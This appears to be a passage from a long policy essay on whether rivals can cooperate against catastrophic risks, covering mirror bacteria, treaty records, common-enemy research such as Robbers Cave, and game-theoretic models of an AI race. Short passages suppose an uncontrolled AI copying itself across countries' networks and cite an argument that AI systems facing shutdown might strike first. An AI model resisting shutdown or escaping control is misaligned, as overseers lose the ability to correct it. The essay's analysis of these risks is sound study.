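Mirror life could be far more dangerous. The proteins and DNA in all known organisms have a particular handedness, like a left or right glove. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that such bacteria might escape immune systems and natural predators and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists, several of whom had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, asked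 that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed that it was safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

Those researchers gave up a project of their own before any accident, which Wiener's account of neglected rare disasters would not predict. But they thought the technology was at least a decade away, and they did not ask chemists to stop making individual mirror molecules, which are useful as drugs. It is too early to call the restraint a success, because hardly anyone could have broken it yet.

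### Choosing what to compare

A forecaster assessing a new threat would normally start with the success rate for similar problems and then adjust for the details, but it is hard to decide which problems are similar. In the discussion under Buck Shlegeris's post, one commenter called the argument over humanity's record "reference class tennis", because each side can answer the other's example with one from a different category.

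The estimate depends heavily on the starting probability. To illustrate this, Shah supposed in the same discussion that a given powerful technology has a 0.1 per cent chance of directly causing human extinction. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 100 raises this to about 9 per cent, near his own estimate for AI. Reaching 50 per cent takes evidence ten times stronger than this, and reaching 90 per cent takes evidence a hundred times stronger. But someone who starts at 1 per cent, perhaps by comparing AI with nuclear weapons rather than with technology in general, would reach 50 per cent on Shah's evidence alone.

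The same is true of the chance that an agreement will succeed. Among all treaties, Hoffman and colleagues found consistent benefits in one policy field out of six. That would be a reason for caution about the next treaty, although it is not a success rate for individual treaties.

Security agreements between rivals look better. Ten examples involving Washington and Moscow are the Baruch Plan, the Antarctic Treaty, the Partial Test Ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the bans on biological and environmental warfare, the 1972 freeze on launchers, the 1987 and 1991 missile treaties and New START. If success means largely achieving the main aim and still being in force, four of the ten qualify: Antarctica, the test ban, non-proliferation and environmental warfare. If ten years of success are enough, the 1987 and 1991 treaties and New START also qualify, which raises the success rate from 40 to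 70 per cent. Both rates would be lower if the list included every proposal abandoned before anyone wrote a draft.

The third class, restraint on dangerous technologies, seems closest to a threat such as mirror life or advanced AI. It is also tiny. Besides germline editing and mirror life, it might include these four:

- In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and resumed them under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California.
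- No one has produced a verified human clone, although UN talks on a treaty ended in 2005 with only a non-binding declaration.
- In 1949 the US government's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead, and the Soviet Union soon had one too.
- The Soviet Union built a vast germ weapons programme despite the ban.

If a single breach counts as failure and mirror life is left out as untested, restraint held in two of five cases. If He Jiankui's experiment is excused and mirror life is counted as a success, restraint held in four of six. These samples are too small to give a precise rate. If the first five cases are treated as random draws, two successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent.

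People also disagree about which past cases are comparable to a new threat. A pessimist can object that cloning and germline editing offer no military advantage. An optimist can reply that the hydrogen bomb was a weapon from the start, whereas most technologies have safer uses that developers can pursue instead. How reliable restraint must be also depends on the danger. Restraint that works 99 times in 100 is excellent for germline editing, where one rogue scientist produced three edited children, a serious but limited wrong. The same success rate could be fatal for mirror bacteria, because a single release could be irreversible.

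### The cases side by side

No class is clearly right, so it is more useful to ask which features the successes share. The scores below are rough judgements. "Cost" means what the key actors had to give up, including any advantage over rivals, and "checking" means how easily outsiders could tell whether those actors had complied.

| Case | Key actors | Cost | Visibility of harm | Ease of checking | Enforcement | Result |
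|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | A handful of producers | Low | High | High | Strong | Succeeded |
| Smallpox | Every infected country | Low | High | High | None | Succeeded |
| Antarctica | Twelve states | Low | Low | High | None | Succeeded |
| Partial test ban | Three states | Low | Moderate | High | None | Succeeded |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | A few dozen capable states | Low for most | High | Moderate | Moderate | Mostly succeeded |
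| Germline editing | Every capable laboratory | Low | Low | Low | National laws | One known breach |
| Polio | Every infected country | Low | Low | Low | None | Unfinished |
| US and Russian warhead limits | Two states | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Lapsed |
| Germ weapons | Every state able to make them | Moderate | Low | Low | None | Broken |
| Climate change | A few large emitters | High | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Far short of target |
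| Covid-19 vaccine sharing | A few dozen rich buyers | High | High | High | None | Failed |
| Baruch Plan | Two states | High | High | Low | Proposed | Failed |

Two features best separate the successes from the other cases in the table. All five successes required little sacrifice from most of those who had to act, and outsiders could check at least moderately well whether they had acted. No other case had both features. The number of actors explains less than one might expect, since the Baruch Plan failed with only two and smallpox eradication succeeded with dozens. Visible harm did not lead countries to share vaccines, and they agreed to the Antarctic Treaty without it.

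Three of the five successes had no enforcement, but this does not show that enforcement is unimportant. Downs argues that agreements that require little of their members need little enforcement. The table includes no demanding agreement with strong enforcement, so it cannot show whether penalties would help one succeed. Hoffman's review suggests that they might.

On this evidence, cooperation against a new threat is more likely to succeed than the average treaty if it requires little sacrifice and compliance is easy to check, and less likely if it requires great sacrifice and violations are easy to hide. But twelve cases are very few. Even if each of the five features could only be high or low, there would be 32 combinations, most of them missing from the table. The cases are also not independent, because the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia appear in most of them. And anyone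 who rates sacrifice and ease of checking after learning how a case ended will tend to judge that the failures were hard cases.

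## Does a common enemy or shared danger unite rivals?

Nearly all the successful agreements required little of the countries that made them. A frightening enough danger might make rivals accept harder terms, if it changed how they saw each other. On 21 September 1987 President Reagan told the UN that he sometimes thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if aliens threatened the Earth. According to the UN General Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Fourth Meeting* (1987), he then asked whether an alien force was not already among us, meaning war. In the same speech he reported that Washington and Moscow had agreed in principle to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles, which they had done without an alien threat.

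The German sociologist Georg Simmel had made a similar argument in 1908. He thought that France owed its sense of being one nation to its wars against the English. But he also warned that war can break up a divided country as well as unite it, because it forces people so close together that they must either get along or separate for good. In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), the American sociologist Lewis Coser added two conditions, both of which rival states may fail to meet. An outside threat unites people only if they already feel to some degree that they belong together, and only if they think it endangers all of them.

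### Why a threat might make people help

*Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews research on the idea that facing the same enemy makes people or groups cooperate more. The enemy can be a person, a group or nature. The research suggests several causes, and not all of them apply to governments.

The simplest reason a shared danger can unite rivals is that they all want to survive it. Suppose a flood would cost each of two farmers 10, and helping to build a wall costs 3. If the flood is low, one farmer can build a good enough wall alone, so the other saves 3 by staying at home. If the flood is high, the wall works only if both help, so neither can free ride. A farmer who expects his neighbour to help then gains 7 by helping too.

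An even greater danger can have the opposite effect. If a wall built by both farmers holds with probability s, and each farmer thinks the other will help with probability p, helping is worthwhile only if 10 × s × p is more than 3. When the wall is 90 per cent likely to hold, a farmer should help if he is more than a third sure of his neighbour. When it is 40 per cent likely to hold, he needs to be more than 75 per cent sure. When it is less than 30 per cent likely to hold, he should not help even if he is certain of his neighbour. *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies* (De Jaegher, 2017) reaches a related result with an evolutionary model. Harsher conditions discourage cooperation when defenders depend heavily on one another's efforts and cooperating requires little sacrifice.

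A threat may also widen people's sense of who "we" are. Members of two groups start to think of themselves as one group and care about losses they would previously have ignored. They could then help each other even where self-interest would not lead them to. Reagan seems to have had this in mind when he hoped that an outside threat would make people recognise their "common bond".

People under threat may also punish those who don't help. Gneezy and Fessler ran economic games in Israel before, during and after the 2006 war with Hezbollah, and found that people paid more during the war to punish uncooperative partners and reward cooperative ones. *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2016) models an attacker who, unlike a storm, can see who has not prepared a defence and strike them, which makes free riding dangerous. But *Network disruption and the common-enemy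 effect* (Hoyer and De Jaegher, 2023) shows that an intelligent enemy can either strengthen a network of partners or make it disintegrate.

Shared interest carries over to states more easily than the other causes do. A wider sense of "us" is harder to create between countries than within them, because governments answer to their own citizens and armies. Punishment requires someone able and willing to impose it.

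### Robbers Cave

In the summer of 1954 the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran a three-week camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma for boys of 11 and 12 who had never met. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) describes how the staff formed two groups of about ten boys each and kept them apart until each had its own leaders and habits. The staff then set the groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, against each other in a tournament with prizes. The Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag, the groups raided each other's cabins, and soon each wanted to avoid the other.

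Sharing pleasant activities did not help. The staff brought the groups together seven times for meals, films or fireworks, but the boys sat apart and traded insults. At the end of one lunch, they threw bread rolls and mashed potato for ten minutes. The staff then created problems that neither group could solve alone. They shut the valve on the camp's water tank, put boulders over it, blocked a tap with sacking and left the thirsty boys to find the problem. Later the groups had to pool their money to get a film, and work together to start the only truck that could fetch their food.

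Hostility returned after the first joint tasks and faded only after several more. The table compares the boys' attitudes at the height of the rivalry and at the end of the camp.

| | Rattlers, before | Rattlers, after | Eagles, before | Eagles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends chosen from the other group | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| Most disliked boys who were in the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |
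| Unfavourable ratings of the other group | 53% | 4.5% | 76.9% | 22.6% |

Most boys still chose friends from their own group, but the groups asked to go home on one bus. On the way, the Rattlers spent a $5 prize on malted milks for everyone.

The Robbers Cave experiment is weaker evidence that common enemies unite rivals than its fame suggests, because Sherif deliberately avoided using one. He had successfully used a common enemy at an earlier camp in 1949. But he argued in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that uniting some groups against others leads to "larger and more devastating conflicts in the long run". So in 1954 he relied on what he called superordinate goals, which both groups badly want and neither can reach alone.

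Later research has shown how far the staff steered the boys. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) reports that the staff adjusted scores to keep the rivalry close, supplied the matches for burning flags, and let the Eagles win the tournament because they feared the team would go home if it lost. They had also picked athletic boys, expecting them to be competitive. Sherif had tried a similar camp in 1953 and ended it early. The boys there had made friends before the staff divided them, and they would not fight. When some of the staff pulled down a tent, hoping that one group would blame the other, the boys put it back up together and suspected the staff, according to Neatorama's *A Real-life Lord of the Flies* (2018). The New Statesman reports that the boys learned they had been in an experiment only when Perry telephoned them some 50 years later.

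Perry's criticism mainly weakens the idea that competition alone turns ordinary boys into enemies. It is also unclear how much the joint tasks reconciled the boys, because Sherif had no comparison camp where rivals spent the same week without them, and the adults who had stirred up the quarrel now wanted it to end. Neither group had anything to gain from an empty water tank, whereas rival governments often do gain something from the activity that endangers them both.

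### Hostile groups and impersonal dangers

Larger experiments have tested threats on people who were not already in conflict. In *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation*, 105 people in groups of three decided how much to pay into a common fund, sometimes while expecting electric shocks. They free rode less when they expected shocks. *Outgroup threat and the emergence of cohesive groups* compared a threat from another group, an environmental threat and no threat among 864 people in six countries. Researchers recorded how close people stood, whether they copied one another's movements and how actively they dealt with the problem. The threat from another group prompted people to act.

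Pat Barclay and Stephen Benard tested the difference between human and impersonal threats more directly, with 120 people in groups of three at the University of Guelph in Canada. In each of 20 rounds, players had 50 or 80 laboratory dollars and could give any amount to their group. Every dollar given earned each member 50 cents and lowered the risk that the whole group would lose its money by half a percentage point. The starting risk ranged from zero to 100 per cent.

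In one experiment, half the groups read that they were running a business that might go bankrupt in an uncertain economy. The other half read that rival businesses might drive them out. The rules and payoffs were identical, and less than 6 per cent of the words in the instructions differed. Players who read about rivals gave about 7 percentage points more of their money. The difference was largest when the danger was low, and it seemed to disappear as failure became nearly certain. An earlier study by Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in which groups had to reach a known threshold, found no difference in cooperation between groups facing rivals and groups facing impersonal targets. The two results are compatible if people cooperate against a grave and obvious danger whatever its source.

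In the University of Guelph's *People Rally More Against Social Threats Than Natural Threats* (2021), Barclay blames the weak response to impersonal dangers partly on people being "terrible at thinking about the future". He also points out that responding to such dangers often requires many people to cooperate, which makes it harder to begin.

Players could also pay to change the level of danger that the others saw, without changing the real danger. They usually exaggerated it. Players with the larger income spent an average of $1.50 a round on this, which made the danger look 7.5 points higher and brought in about $1.80 in extra contributions from the other two. Barclay and Benard (2013), in *Who Cries Wolf, and When?*, had found in three earlier studies that people in privileged positions spent more on exaggeration, and that less cooperative people exaggerated more. A call to unite against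 a threat may therefore come from someone who wants others to contribute, so a government has good reason to doubt a rival's warnings, even when they are true.

### When danger divides people

In all these experiments, the people who cooperated were already on the same side or had only just met. *Opposing and Promoting Effects* (2025) finds that between groups with a history, the same threat can promote or hinder cooperation, depending on how they already got on. This is consistent with Coser's first condition. Field studies also suggest that war makes people more cooperative, but mostly towards their own side. Bauer and colleagues reviewed such studies in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016) and found that people who had experienced more wartime violence joined more community groups and gave more in experimental games, but there was much weaker evidence that they became kinder to outsiders.

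Danger also divides people when they can escape it alone. Gross and De Dreu (2019) gave groups a problem that members could solve together or, at greater expense, alone. Many members bought the private solution, and their groups wasted money or failed to pay for the joint one. Governments acted similarly when they hoarded Covid-19 vaccines. If safety is scarce, rivals may fight over it. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013) combined 60 studies of climate and violence and estimated that a large departure from normal temperature or rainfall raises the frequency of conflict between groups by about 14 per cent. Other researchers dispute how far the studies can support a single figure.

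People may also look for someone to blame. During the Black Death, Christians in many European towns accused Jews of poisoning wells and murdered them, although Jews were dying of plague too. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019) compared plague deaths and persecution town by town. Towns with higher death rates were less likely to persecute Jews, as were towns where Jews did work that others depended on. Belief in conspiracy theories made persecution more likely. A severe danger may therefore keep people from attacking a minority, but only if they recognise that they need that minority.

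### The alliance against Hitler

The wartime alliance against Nazi Germany is the strongest example of an enemy uniting rivals. Britain and the United States had sent troops against the Bolsheviks after the Russian Revolution, and the Soviet Union wanted capitalism overthrown. Yet when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Britain took the Soviet side. The United States entered the war that December, and the three countries fought together until Germany's defeat. The United States sent the Soviet Union supplies worth about $11 billion, including hundreds of thousands of trucks.

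They united late, however. Britain, France and the Soviet Union discussed an alliance in the summer of 1939, when all three had reason to fear Germany. The talks failed, partly because Poland would not let Soviet troops cross its territory. That August Stalin signed a pact with Hitler instead, which gave him half of Poland and, he hoped, time to prepare. The alliance formed only after Germany attacked the Soviet Union and Stalin could no longer avoid the danger through a separate deal.

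Fighting a common enemy did not make the Allies trust each other either. Stalin suspected his allies of delaying their landing in France so that Germans and Russians would go on killing each other. The Americans and British hid the atomic bomb from him, while his spies stole its secrets. Within days of Germany's surrender in May 1945, the United States cut supplies to the Soviet Union so abruptly that some ships turned round at sea. That month Churchill asked his planners to study a war against the Soviet Union.

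The wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union shows that a common enemy can make rivals cooperate closely and sacrifice a great deal without liking each other. That may be enough for an existential threat, since the cooperation has to last only as long as the danger. Germany's surrender ended the danger that united the allies, but the danger from a powerful technology may have no such end. Fear of the Soviet Union later helped make France and West Germany allies, and their partnership has outlasted the Soviet Union. By 1991 they also had decades of trade and shared institutions, which the United States and the Soviet Union never built.

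### Earthquakes and epidemics

Natural disasters are a favourable test of whether shared danger can reconcile enemies, because they create urgent needs and nobody can be accused of planning them. Ilan Kelman, a disaster researcher who has studied this question for more than two decades, concludes on his website, Disaster Diplomacy, that disasters can speed up diplomacy for some weeks or months if talks, trade or other links already exist. Over several years, changes of leadership and old distrust matter more, and disasters sometimes make conflicts worse. In an article for the Middle East Institute, Kelman and two colleagues report that they found no case in which disaster work had created new diplomacy.

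The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 hit two countries with civil wars. In the Indonesian province of Aceh, where well over 100,000 people died, the government and separatist rebels signed a peace agreement within eight months. But the two sides had made secret contact before the tsunami, and an army offensive had already weakened the rebels. In Sri Lanka, where more than 30,000 people died, the government and the Tamil Tigers quarrelled over how to share the aid, and full-scale war resumed in 2006. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Disaster diplomacy in Aceh* concludes that disasters often help talks along but rarely start them.

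Natural disasters are an imperfect comparison because most hit one country much harder than its rival, and the worst is over by the time diplomats meet. Covid-19 was a better test because it threatened every country at once and lasted for years. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. The same month, the foreign ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, could not agree on a joint statement because the Americans insisted on the term "Wuhan virus". The Security Council took more than three months to support the UN secretary-general's call for a worldwide ceasefire, largely because China and the United States disagreed about mentioning the World Health Organization.

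Scientists in the two countries kept exchanging data, so the danger did produce cooperation among people who already worked together. Their governments had someone to blame and a way to protect their own citizens first. The pandemic also killed too few people to threaten any government's survival. A deadlier one might have made the two governments cooperate more or compete harder for whatever protection was available.

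### AI as a common enemy

An AI system that nobody could control would threaten every government, whatever its ideology, because dictators and elected presidents alike would lose power to it. It could also copy itself onto computers in other countries, so an accident in one country would soon endanger the others. This gives governments the shared interest that allows a common enemy to unite rivals. If the system looked for the worst-defended networks, it would also punish free riders, as the attacker does in De Jaegher and Hoyer's model. Because it would act like an opponent, people might respond to it more strongly than they do to a virus or a warming climate.

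But before such a system exists, the danger comes from the rivals' own projects. Once the Allies were at war with Hitler, none of them stood to gain from strengthening his army. Companies and governments, by contrast, are building advanced AI because they expect it to bring them wealth and military power. Each can also believe that its own system will protect it from the other's, and so hope to escape the danger alone, as Stalin did when he made his pact with Hitler. The danger is also disputed, so Coser's second condition, that people agree they are all threatened, is not yet met.

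Each government is also likely to think its rival's project more dangerous than its own. Suppose country A believes that its own work adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and country B's adds 10, while B believes the reverse. If either stopped alone, it would think it had removed only 2 of the 12 points. If both thought that each project added 6, stopping alone would look three times as useful. The bias discourages either country from stopping first. They could still agree to stop together, since each would expect to remove 10 points of risk by giving up a project that it thinks adds only 2. But each would probably demand that the other stop first and accept stricter inspections, which is roughly how the Baruch Plan failed.

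Proponents can reply that rivals have cooperated against a danger of their own making. The United States and the Soviet Union built the weapons that threatened them both, yet they set up a hotline and warned each other of missile launches. They did this because each feared an accident, and they needed neither an outside enemy nor affection for each other. The United States and China could similarly warn each other about escaped AI systems and share ways to contain them, even while they compete.

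This reply is convincing for measures that require little sacrifice. It is less convincing for halting or strictly limiting development, because the hotline did not require either side to give up a weapon. Proponents may hope that a serious accident would make governments accept more. Covid-19 and the tsunami suggest that this would depend on whether governments could blame a rival for the accident, whether each could protect itself alone, and whether their officials were already talking. The AI incidents of 2026 were a first, fairly mild test of this.

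### How the idea could backfire

Calling AI an enemy could make matters worse. The public may take the enemy to be the other country's AI, and a leader who wants money for a national programme has a reason to encourage that belief. In Barclay and Benard's experiment, threats from people drew larger contributions, and the players with the most to protect exaggerated the threats. A campaign meant to unite humanity could therefore increase funding for the race it was supposed to stop. Sherif's objection to common enemies also applies, since an alliance against "dangerous AI" could easily become an alliance against the countries that build it.

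If officials exaggerate a danger and nothing happens, people will take the next warning less seriously, and rivals will suspect that the first was a trick to slow them down. Salib and Goldstein raise a different objection in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), arguing that if people treat capable AI systems as enemies to be switched off, those systems would have a reason to strike first. They also argue that legal rights, such as the right to own property, could give both sides something to lose. Their argument assumes that AI systems will have goals of their own and respond to incentives, which is uncertain.

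A safer approach would use joint tasks, the part of Sherif's experiment that did not need an enemy. Governments could work together on particular problems that none can solve alone, such as tracing an AI system that has spread across several countries' networks. They would probably have to do so repeatedly. At Robbers Cave, the boys went back to insulting each other after the first joint task, and governments have older quarrels and more to gain from them.

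## Are the countries and companies building AI in a race that none can afford to leave?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, who runs the American company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development of AI so that safety research could catch up. But a company that slows down alone may lose the lead to one that doesn't, and governments have the same worry about each other. Whether a company or country would be worse off for leaving the race depends on what the winner would gain, how dangerous the race is, and whether its rivals are really in it.

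### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so when e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

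Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If n teams take the same precautions, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating an equally careful rival is worth se. But 1/n of the time the team would have won anyway, and a disaster is now more likely by ε. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

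se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity raise the chance. A higher μ lowers it, because skill then matters more than haste.

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, but its safety level, s, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety level to just below s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up, where e is the enmity between the teams, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake if the leader keeps s at Δ/e. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

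The table applies the model's formulas to races in which μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and so will a leader that knows a rival is close behind. In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Either of the other two cases, in which teams know only their own capability or know everyone's, can be the more dangerous. With two teams and both enmity and μ at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if all capabilities are public. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. If μ is 5, enmity is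 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and the best of five is rarely weak.

The model gives a reason to be wary of publishing how close rivals are, but not to hide safety precautions from inspectors, since the harmful information concerns capability. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement requires. In a later model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz reviews, closely matched rivals are also especially dangerous, and investing in safety can backfire if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

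### A game in which countries can hold back

Armstrong's teams can choose how carefully to race but can't agree to stop. Suppose instead that two countries can each race or hold back, with these illustrative payoffs. If both hold back, each gets 50. If one races alone, it gets 90 and the other gets 10, unless there is a catastrophe, which costs both 200. If racing alone carries a risk r, the racer expects

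90(1 − r) − 200r = 90 − 290r.

At a 10 per cent risk, the expected payoff from racing while the other country holds back is 61, more than the 50 from mutual restraint, so restraint fails. At 20 per cent the payoff falls to 32, and each country prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. The preference changes at a risk of 40/290, or about 14 per cent.

If the other country races anyway, the one that holds back expects 10 − 210r. Suppose joining the race would give it an even chance of winning, so it would expect 50 if there is no catastrophe. The result then depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. The last two columns show what each country gets if the total risk stays the same, and if each project independently carries the full risk.

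| Risk from one racer | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race, same total risk | Both race, separate risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 61 | −11 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 15% | 50 | 46.5 | −21.5 | 12.5 | −19.4 |
| 20% | 50 | 32 | −32 | 0 | −40 |

If a second racer adds no danger, a country whose rival is racing is always better off joining in. At a 20 per cent risk, holding back then makes sense for a country only if it is at least 64 per cent confident that the other will too. If each racer adds a separate risk, holding back is better whatever the other country does once the risk r exceeds 16 per cent, so neither country needs to trust the other.

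The switching point also depends on the stakes. If a lone winner gets 70 instead of 90, that point falls from 14 per cent to 7 per cent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, it falls to 4 per cent.

### When the players disagree about the risk

Suppose country A puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent and country B at 25 per cent. A expects 75.5 from racing alone, so it races. B expects only 17.5 from racing alone and would have held back if A had. But B knows that A will race, and if it thinks the total risk will be the same either way, it expects −42.5 from holding back and −12.5 from joining. So it joins, even though it sees a one-in-four chance of catastrophe. B would stay out only if it thought its own project added enough risk to outweigh the benefit of joining.

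Evidence that convinces the less worried country of the danger is therefore more useful than further warnings to the country already afraid. A race can also start by mistake. If both countries put the risk at 20 per cent but each thinks the other puts it at 5 per cent, both will race, although both would have preferred restraint.

Researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe fall on both sides of the switching point. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome.

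### Does greater danger stop a race?

Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and vary how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning. If it is bad enough, both countries pause out of self-interest. If it is somewhat less bad, they pause only if they trust each other. If it is milder still, both race, especially when neither is ahead. In another outcome, the leader pauses and the country behind tries to overtake it. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) makes pausing more attractive. Two of the authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the work has not yet been peer reviewed.

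*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which countries deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that a greater risk of catastrophe makes this region larger. Both results can be right because they rest on different assumptions. This paper assumes that the winner gets nearly all the benefit while everyone shares the catastrophe, so a country that stays out gives up its chance to win but avoids little of the danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also finds that countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but it assumes that they value being ahead more than being safe.

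A pause may also be easier to agree on early. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two equally advanced companies pause together if their systems are only a little beyond what safety research can handle, and race if they are far beyond it. Faster safety research makes a pause more likely, but the companies may still race even if that research almost keeps pace with development.

### The case for a democratic lead

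Many American supporters of racing think it is safest for a democracy to win. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), "the free world's very survival will be at stake". AGI means AI that matches the most competent people at every intellectual task. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes him and collects similar statements. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz called Chinese dominance of AI the technology's greatest risk. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government called it "imperative" that America and its allies win the race.

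These supporters expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country. Many accept that AI could escape human control, but Aschenbrenner saw this as a further reason to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his argument that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The leader could use part of its lead for safety work and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Supporters can add that researchers need powerful systems to learn how to control them, so a pause might delay safety research as well.

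Armstrong's model partly supports Aschenbrenner. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams (Δ/e), so a big enough lead allows complete safety. But under the same formula a narrow lead is very dangerous, and a country that races cannot be sure of a big one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a rival could steal the finished system. Observers generally rate AI companies' cybersecurity at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop the most determined state attackers. A rival that feared defeat might also sabotage or bomb data centres.

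Even a secure lead would make people safer only if the leader chose to slow down. Rendall and colleagues argue that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about keeping superintelligence under control. They also warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States. The case for a lead is therefore convincing only if the leader can protect it and is willing to use it to slow down, and a country that won by putting speed first may not be willing.

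### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs in three steps.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

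In the first step, they argue that a race would increase several dangers, only one of which is AI that disobeys its makers. Someone could use obedient AI to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a war. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more powerful one replaces it.

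That step makes a race look worse, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The later steps change the countries' incentives more, but they are also more disputable. The winner's prize shrinks only if a rival can stay close behind, and cooperation is worth 5 only if countries can enforce safety standards and share research.

Even in the last row, a country that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so a supporter of racing can accept the whole table and still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country's own racing makes its rival more likely to do so. This is a fair answer while the rival is undecided, but it also requires some way to check that the rival has held back, which the next section covers.

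They are cautious about one alternative, which is to deter rivals from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. This might buy time, but it could lead to nuclear war, and better algorithms would eventually let developers manage without the large data centres that make easy targets. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries instead share methods of controlling AI. This is safer and doesn't depend on trust, because no country wants its rival to lose control of an AI. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

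### Is China running the same race?

These arguments usually assume that China is racing too. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They find neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argued that the governments of the US and China were investing little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were free to download.

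China's plans also stress other goals. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services, and sets targets for how widely people use it. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed the American company Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

There is evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a pause, cites a plan by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has said his goal is AGI. These companies' ambitions don't show that the Chinese government shares them, though a secret programme would not appear in public speeches or budgets.

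The evidence supports the doubters' narrower claim that Beijing has not publicly committed itself to winning a race to superintelligence. It is a much weaker guide to what China would do if it thought America was about to succeed. Different goals may not make the two countries much safer either, because a country that wants better factories and software may train the same kind of general-purpose system as one that wants to dominate the world, and could lose control of it just as easily.

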